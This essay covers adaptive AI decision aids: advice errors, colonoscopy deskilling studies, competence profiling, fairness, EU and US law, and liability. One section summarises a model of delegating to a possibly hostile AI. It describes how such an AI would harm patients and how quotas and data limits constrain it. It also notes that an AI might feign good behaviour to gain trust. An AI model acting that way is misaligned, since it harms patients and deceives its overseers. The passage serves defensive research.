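An aid can also fail by giving no advice to someone who needs it. For example, it might estimate Bob's accuracy on type A cases at 80% when it is actually 65%, and so leave him to decide those cases alone even though its own accuracy on them is 75%.

This error can correct itself if the outcomes become known, because Bob makes all of these decisions unaided. Suppose the 80% estimate of his accuracy has the weight of 100 past cases. After about 50 more cases at his true accuracy, the estimate will fall below 75%, and the aid will start to advise him. By then he will have made about 5 avoidable mistakes. An aid that underrates its user can't correct itself this way, because it advises him constantly and the record no longer shows how accurate he is unaided.

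If outcomes never become known, the aid may never detect that it has overrated someone. Giving that person no advice could make matters worse if they know how the aid works, because they may take the lack of advice as a sign that they are probably right.

One way to limit the harm is to ask for the user's answer and contradict it only when the aid is nearly certain. For example, an aid might normally give no advice on a kind of case that a doctor gets right 90% of the time. If the aid has a 98% chance of being right on one of these cases and she chooses the other answer, the chance that the aid is right is still about 84%. The aid should withhold its answer only if her estimated competence is above 98%.

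### Delegating to an AI whose aims are uncertain

So far, the aid's errors have been unintentional. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how much to delegate to a highly capable AI that may be working against its user. In their model, a hospital's treatment is worth +1 to a patient who needs it and −1 to one who doesn't, and withholding it is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each age group needs the treatment but not which patients do. The AI may be able to identify them, but the hospital can't check how.

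The hospital can fix how many patients in each group receive the treatment and let the AI choose which ones. Suppose it sets each group's number equal to the number of patients in that group who need the treatment. An AI with the right aims may choose exactly those patients, while a hostile one may choose as many as possible who don't need it. The table applies Fudenberg and Liang's formulas to the three groups in their example.

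| Age group | Share who need treatment | Net benefit per 100 patients without AI | Best case with AI | Worst case with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 4 | 52 | −44 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Without AI, the hospital treats everyone in the two younger groups and no one in the oldest. In every group, the possible gain from the AI equals the possible loss. The hospital should therefore rely on the AI in all three groups if it gives more weight to the best case, and in none if it gives more weight to the worst case.

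The hospital can get a better trade-off by also limiting the data the AI sees. It should then rely on the AI first in the group closest to 50%, here the youngest adults, and last in the group furthest from it, the over-75s. For the over-75s, it should never exclude data just because they might show too clearly that the treatment will help someone. But it may want to exclude data that could clearly show that the treatment will harm someone, because a hostile AI could use them to choose its victims.

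The youngest group resembles the weak user in the earlier argument. The hospital's own knowledge about this group is barely better than a coin toss, so it has the most to gain from the AI and the most to lose. But its limit on the number of treatments works even though nobody at the hospital can tell which patients need treatment. Of every 100 patients over 75, 90 don't need it. Without a limit, a hostile AI could treat all 90 of them instead of 10. Designers can use similar limits for weak users, for example by having someone investigate if an aid starts to recommend surgery more often than usual.

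The model assumes that the AI either fully shares the hospital's aims or fully opposes them, but most errors lie somewhere between. It also covers only one round of decisions. A real hospital could start with a few patients and learn from the results, although an AI might behave well at first in order to be trusted with more.

### Heeding a superior source

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a principle of epistemic deference that would apply to an AI that is well-intentioned and more accurate than any person. According to this principle, a future superintelligence would probably be right more often than we are on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. An opposing view, which draws on Aristotle, is that using our own judgement is part of living well. Judgement also needs practice, so people who always defer may lose it.

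The principle of epistemic heed, which is meant to satisfy both views, is that people should reason for themselves as much as possible while paying careful attention to the superior source. A person first forms a judgement, then tries to understand the source's opinion and the reasons for it, and then compares the two. Where they differ, the person takes the source's superiority seriously and tends to follow the source when that superiority is clear.

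One objection is that this wastes effort, because thinking about a right answer doesn't make it any more correct. Defenders of the principle can reply that saving effort isn't the only aim, just as people go running even though a car would be faster.

The reply explains why someone might choose to reason about their own life, but it is less convincing when their mistakes would harm other people. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time and an AI 95% of the time, with independent errors. The AI will be right in 93% of their disagreements. Patients do about as well as they would under deference if the doctor almost always follows the AI after thinking, but worse if she often trusts her own reasoning instead.

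Heeding also protects people less against a hostile AI than it may seem to, because they have to notice that the AI's reasons are bad, which weak users find difficult. The stronger argument for heeding a fallible AI is that it keeps people's skills in use, if those skills do decline without practice.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a decline in skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still performed many colonoscopies without it.

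The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

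But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Detection rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest before the AI, which could be regression to the mean. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

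With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8 percentage points. They suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because regular use of AI makes doctors worse when they work without it in the comparison group. It is also possible that the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes in patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations, and found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI.

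A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
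|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Their rate was also higher after they no longer had it, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of that increase. For the experienced doctors, the data don't rule out a fall of about 5 points.

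Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether, in which case the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. The studies also counted different growths. The Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

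Neither study shows whether AI slows learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were on average about 7 months into the study in the first phase and about 24 months in the last, so one might expect them to have improved. Without a group that never used AI, we can't tell whether AI held them back. Some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors trained without it. But they compared only six doctors, using existing records, so differences between the doctors could explain the result.

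### An adviser whose user learns

An aid that fits its advice to people's current competence may keep them from improving. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study this with a model in which an algorithm chooses which tests a doctor runs and the doctor interprets the results. Each test has a true importance, and the doctor has a belief about it that may be wrong. The doctor's expected error on a patient is:

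sum over tests run of (true importance − believed importance)² + sum over tests not run of (true importance)²

Running a test therefore helps only if the doctor's mistake about its importance is smaller than its true importance. In Noti and colleagues' example, three tests have true importances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor would overreact to its result. For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend only the other two, because the error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor runs all three.

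Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true importance after using it once. If she runs all three tests on every patient, her error is 0.2525 on the first patient and zero after that. If she runs only the two tests she understands fairly well, her error is 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on each later one, because she never learns to use the best test. By the third patient, her total error is lower with all three tests.

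The best choice depends on how much the algorithm's designer values later patients. If each patient counts δ times as much as the one before, the algorithm in this example should recommend the first test when δ is above 0.64. More generally, Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm should choose more informative tests when its designer gives more weight to later decisions, and that faster learning by the user has the same effect. They also prove that the algorithm never has to change its selection as the doctor learns, because delaying a test that is worth learning only postpones the benefit.

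The model rests on the optimistic assumption that the doctor will eventually learn the truth about any test she uses often enough and never forget it. It also leaves open which patients should bear the extra error while she learns. The error for the first patient is almost three times as high as necessary so that later patients can benefit. A hospital could avoid this by letting the doctor practise on old cases.

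### Keeping people's skills in use

It isn't always worth giving up much to preserve a skill. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time but unavailable for 20 of every 1,000 cases, and a person's competence falls from 80% to 70% because they always follow it. They will make about 2 more mistakes when it is unavailable, but following it on the other 980 cases will prevent about 147. Skill matters more when the person has to catch the aid's errors or supply the right answers that others use to test it. It also matters in colonoscopy, because the AI can only mark growths that the doctor has brought into view.

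One way to preserve skill is to have people decide before they see the advice. This makes them form a view on every case and gives the designer the data to score their reliance. In *Who Should I Trust*, using this method selectively also improved accuracy. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept advice, as a possible remedy for loss of skill. But people may not try hard on their first answer, and judging first is difficult when the AI marks growths on live video.

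An aid can also withhold its answer and show only evidence or an explanation, leaving the person to draw the conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues found only weak evidence that this helps people learn. It also made some people more likely to follow misleading explanations. Withholding the answer may therefore suit cases where the aid is reliable and a mistake would do little harm.

Regular practice without advice may not be enough to prevent loss of skill, though it seems the most direct remedy. Doctors in the Polish study performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate on those still fell. If the AI caused the decline, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. One possible reason is the lack of feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day.

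Practising on recorded colonoscopies with known growths would give endoscopists that feedback without putting patients at risk. Ma and colleagues' participants probably improved after 20 practice cases with feedback, although guessing incomes is much easier to practise than endoscopy. The endoscopists' unaided decisions on the recordings could also be used in the competence profile.

The remedies matter most for trainees. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority in using AI, because they are the ones who find more polyps with it. They also have the most left to learn, and nobody yet knows whether the AI slows their learning. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning trainees to use the AI either from the start or only after a year of unaided work, then testing both groups without it.

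## Fairness, privacy and legal limits on profiling decision makers

Carol and Dan each decide 10 cases without help and get 9 right. The aid adjusts each score towards the average of a comparison population by counting that average as 20 extra cases. Carol's population averages 70% and Dan's 60%, so the aid estimates her competence at 77% and his at 70%. If the aid is right 75% of the time, it will advise Dan but leave Carol to decide alone, although their records are identical.

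Dan could not have avoided this, because even getting all 10 cases right would have given him an estimate of only 73%. If both keep getting 90% of their cases right, Carol's estimate reaches 75% after about 7 cases and Dan's after 20.

### Equal records, unequal estimates

Statisticians call this Kelley's paradox, after an equation equivalent to the shrinkage formula. Wainer (2000) illustrates it with two people from different groups who both score midway between their groups' averages. The equation lowers the estimate for the person from the group with the lower average and raises it for the other. Wainer and Brown (2007), in *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*, count it among the three best-known paradoxes of its kind and illustrate all three with data on medical school admission and licensing.

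Separate averages make the estimates more accurate if the averages are right. The table compares three starting points, assuming two populations of equal size and 10 cases per person. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true competence.

| Starting point | Carol | Dan | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own population's average | 77% | 70% | 8.5 points |
| Average of both populations | 73% | 73% | 9.1 points |
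| None | 90% | 90% | 14.6 points |

Shrinking the scores provides most of the benefit. Using separate averages adds only 0.6 points of accuracy, and this advantage almost disappears by 100 cases.

The averages may also be wrong. Perhaps Dan's colleagues score 60% because their hospital gets harder cases, and they would average 70% on Carol's cases. The estimate of Dan's accuracy is then 7 points too low, and if the aid advises him on every case, it will have no unaided decisions to use to correct that estimate.

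Even if the averages are right, Dan can object to the population the designer chose for his estimate. He can't object only that the estimate depends on what other people did, because Carol's does too, and so would one based on the average of both populations. If Dan is a first-year trainee and 60% is the average for first-year trainees, the comparison seems reasonable, because training affects skill and he won't be a trainee forever. If 60% is the average for his ethnic group, he can never leave that population, and its average may reflect worse schooling or biased records. Among people whose true competence is 80%, about 38% of those in Carol's population would be free of the aid after 10 cases, and nobody in Dan's would.

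Using one average for everyone removes this inequality, but Carol would then get advice from an aid that is probably slightly worse than she is. Following it would lower her expected accuracy by about 2 points. Another option is to test everyone on more archived cases. After 50 cases at the same success rate, separate averages would put Carol and Dan 3 points apart instead of 7. At three minutes per case, the 40 extra cases would take each of them two hours. For most aids, a common average and a longer test are probably worth the lost accuracy and extra time.

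Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting people for jobs or promotion. Lowering the estimate of Dan's competence because of his ethnic group would probably break this rule if the estimate affected a promotion. It is less clear whether the rule covers an aid used only to choose whom to advise.

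A designer who wants to check whether the estimates are unfair to an ethnic group needs to know people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This exception does not allow the designer to set Dan's starting point by his ethnicity.

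### Who sees and controls the profile

An estimate of a doctor's competence can help an AI aid advise her, but her employer can also use it to rank, discipline or dismiss her. If she expects this, she has a reason to hide her mistakes, which would make the estimate less useful for advising her. Suppose she gets 80 of 100 cases right and conceals half of her 20 errors. Her record will show 80 right out of 90, or 89%. An aid that is right 85% of the time will then stop advising her because she appears more accurate, and her accuracy will be 5 points lower than if she had followed its advice.

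Patients have an interest in disclosure. If a doctor's record suggests that she misses nearly half of all tumours, it is hard to justify hiding this from everyone who could act on it. One compromise is to keep the profile out of her personnel file but let a very low estimate of her accuracy trigger a formal assessment with its own test. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a partial precedent. It makes safety reports that hospitals send to registered organisations confidential and keeps them out of most lawsuits, so that people can report errors with less fear.

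Estimates of people's competence are hard to keep secret because the AI aid's behaviour reveals them. If Dan's screen always shows a recommendation and Carol's never does, a colleague who sees both screens can guess how each was rated.

The profile could instead belong to the doctor, who would keep it in her own account and let the aid read it while she works. She could take it to a new job, and her employer could not search it. But the hospital could not check whether the aid was using it properly, and she could delete the cases that made her look bad. A signed record that she could withhold but not edit would prevent such deletions.

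Deleting old cases limits what an employer can do with them later, but it also makes the estimate of a person's skill less precise. If a doctor decides 160 relevant cases a year and gets 70% right, keeping six months of cases gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Keeping two years reduces it to 5 points, though the older cases may no longer reflect her current skill.

Deletion also makes it harder to contest an estimate. Suppose a doctor has a score of 14 out of 20, and later biopsies show that two of the six answers marked wrong were correct. Her score should rise from 70% to 80%, which could change whether she gets advice. She can prove this only if the hospital still has the cases, so deleting them while keeping the score would be the worst combination for her. A right to contest also requires someone with the authority to change the recorded answer.

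If an aid adapts silently, doctors can't correct a profile they don't know exists. But disclosure makes the estimate of their competence easier to game and will lead some people to doubt it. It would be reasonable to tell everyone that the aid adapts and what evidence it uses, and to let those who want to know more see their own estimate, its margin of error and the cases behind it.

### The charge of paternalism

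In the Kenyan business experiment, an AI assistant helped stronger businesses but harmed weaker ones. A bank that wanted to help its customers could therefore offer the assistant only to the stronger businesses. This could be paternalistic, because the bank would be denying weaker owners a tool their competitors have, for their own good, based on an average that will be wrong for some of them.

An aid that treats everyone the same is no more neutral than a tailored one, because every aid's designer decides what to show. But a uniform aid doesn't single anyone out as less able to handle information, so consent is a better defence of tailoring than this argument. The bank could tell weaker owners what happened in the experiment and let them decide whether to use the assistant. An aid could likewise put a hidden recommendation behind a button, as Buçinca and colleagues' aid sometimes did.

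John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to restrict their freedom. He allowed an exception for keeping someone off an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. A decision aid can nearly always warn its user in time, so Mill's objection is strongest against concealment, such as rewording a text to lower someone's confidence without telling them.

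The paternalism objection is much weaker when other people bear the consequences. If a hospital restricts what a doctor sees to protect her patients, it isn't being paternalistic towards her, because the restriction isn't for her own good. She may still find it insulting, and the hospital owes her evidence that the restriction works.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its first example is performance at work, so an automated competence profile of an employee fits almost exactly. Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)* explains that the data must relate to an identifiable person. A single rule for everyone based on anonymous totals is therefore not profiling. A three-person panel's record might still count, because a unanimous mistake reveals how each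 member voted.

The GDPR allows an employer to profile employees if it has a legal basis. Consent is a weak basis because employees may not feel free to refuse. The employer must also tell employees what it uses their data for and give them a copy of the data on request, so an EU hospital could not lawfully keep doctors' profiles secret from them as a matter of routine.

Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, such decisions are allowed only with explicit consent, when necessary for a contract, or when authorised by law. The organisation also needs safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

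Showing a doctor a recommendation probably doesn't affect her enough to fall under Article 22, but suspending her automatically would. Article 22 may still apply even if a manager signs off on the suspension. Helbing cites a 2023 ruling in which the EU's highest court applied it to a credit agency's automated score, to the extent that a lender based its decision directly on that score. Article 22 could similarly apply to a vendor whose competence scores effectively determine who loses their job.

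Article 22 also protects patients. If a system sends a weak doctor's cases to the machine, her patients may be subject to fully automated decisions. The same problem could arise if she remains nominally in charge but always follows the aid, as Bob does in the worked example. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. So the more an aid relies on its user to defer, the harder it is to claim that a human made the decision.

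The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026, the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. By June, the AI and data protection halves of the package had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The AI half became law in July. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a reproduction of the legal text, lists Article 22 as still in force in the EU. The United Kingdom has replaced it with four articles, 22A to 22D, which allow more automated decisions as long as people can challenge them.

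### The AI Act and competent oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A system that routes cases to doctors according to their track records probably belongs on that list. An aid that fits its advice to the user is harder to classify, because it evaluates performance only to give better advice. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people. In July 2026, Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described the Commission's classification guidelines as still a draft.

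An employer that finds a new use for the profile may take on much heavier duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal obligations of its provider. For example, if a hospital used profiles from an aid that was intended only to advise doctors, and wasn't high-risk, to choose whom to dismiss, it could have to meet the same requirements as a company that sells such systems. The maximum fine for most breaches of the Act's obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

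The 2026 amendments delayed most of these rules. According to the National Law Review, the duties for systems used in employment had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Revised duty to support staff's AI literacy, and wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III systems, including those that evaluate workers | 2 December 2027 |
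| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A diagnostic aid that also evaluates doctors could therefore be subject to two of these dates. Other systems on the market before the duties apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning appeared on the screen, but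 not whether anyone kept it in mind. Counting the wrong recommendations each person accepted would give better evidence, but it means profiling those people.

Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an organisation that continuously measures its overseers' competence may be running a high-risk system for evaluating workers. It would then have to tell those workers and their representatives before using the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. National rules can go further. German works councils, for example, have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

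The EU AI Act's revised duty on AI literacy requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act also doesn't define the competence that Article 26 requires. For someone who oversees an AI, the ability to catch its errors probably matters more than how accurate they are without it.

An occasional test may satisfy Article 26 with much less monitoring. Suppose a hospital tests overseers on 50 archived cases and requires 42 right answers. About 94% of people who are right 90% of the time would pass, compared with about 9% of those who are right 75% of the time. The hospital could then keep the result and delete the individual answers once the period for contesting them had passed. Marking the test by hand would also keep it outside the definition of profiling, which covers only automated processing. But the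 result would be weak evidence of how the overseer behaves on a busy day two years later.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so the rules depend on what an organisation does with a profile. Title VII's ban on employment discrimination extends to practices that exclude far more people from one protected group than from another, unless the employer can show that the practices are job-related. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has banned uses with a discriminatory effect.

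A company that collected doctors' profiles and sold them to prospective employers might also fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would let doctors see and dispute their records.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, on the condition that clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation and that the software isn't meant to be their main reason for a decision. Software that urges its least competent users to defer to it would have trouble qualifying. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify at all.

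### Liability for a profile nobody acted on

Suppose an AI aid's profile of a doctor indicates that she lacks the skill to handle a case, the aid does nothing, and she harms the patient. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital or the aid's developer. A negligence case would depend largely on what each of them knew or should have known, and the profile would be evidence of that.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a second opinion costs $200 and halves the chance of an error, and an error costs the patient $5,000 on average. If the doctor is right 95% of the time, the second opinion prevents $125 of expected harm, which is less than it costs. If the doctor is right 70% of the time, it prevents $750, which is more than it costs.

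A hospital's estimate of a doctor's accuracy can be too rough for ranking doctors and still be good enough to require a precaution, so uncertainty alone does not justify failing to act. A doctor with 14 right answers out of 20 is unlikely to be more than 85% accurate, and even at 85% the second opinion would prevent $375 of harm.

The patient also has to prove that the precaution would have made a difference. Suppose the aid had the right answer but didn't show it, and this doctor accepts only 40% of the advice that contradicts her. Showing her the answer would probably not have changed her decision, so the claim could fail under the usual standard of "more likely than not", although some American states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome. The developer could escape liability because the doctor was stubborn, even though the profile that showed her stubbornness might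 also have shown that she needed a second opinion from a colleague.

Developers will find it harder to avoid such claims in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, which could include competence profiles. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as those from bad investment advice.

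Liability can also distort how people use the aid. If a doctor overrules its advice and is wrong, a lawyer can use the record of that decision against her, so she may follow the advice to protect herself. If she is more accurate than the aid, deferring to it would lead to more mistakes.

Hospitals have a similar reason to avoid measuring competence, because a hospital that never profiles its doctors can say it had no warning. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what the hospital should have known. Ignorance would be a poor defence if the hospital could have tested the doctor on 20 archived cases in an hour.
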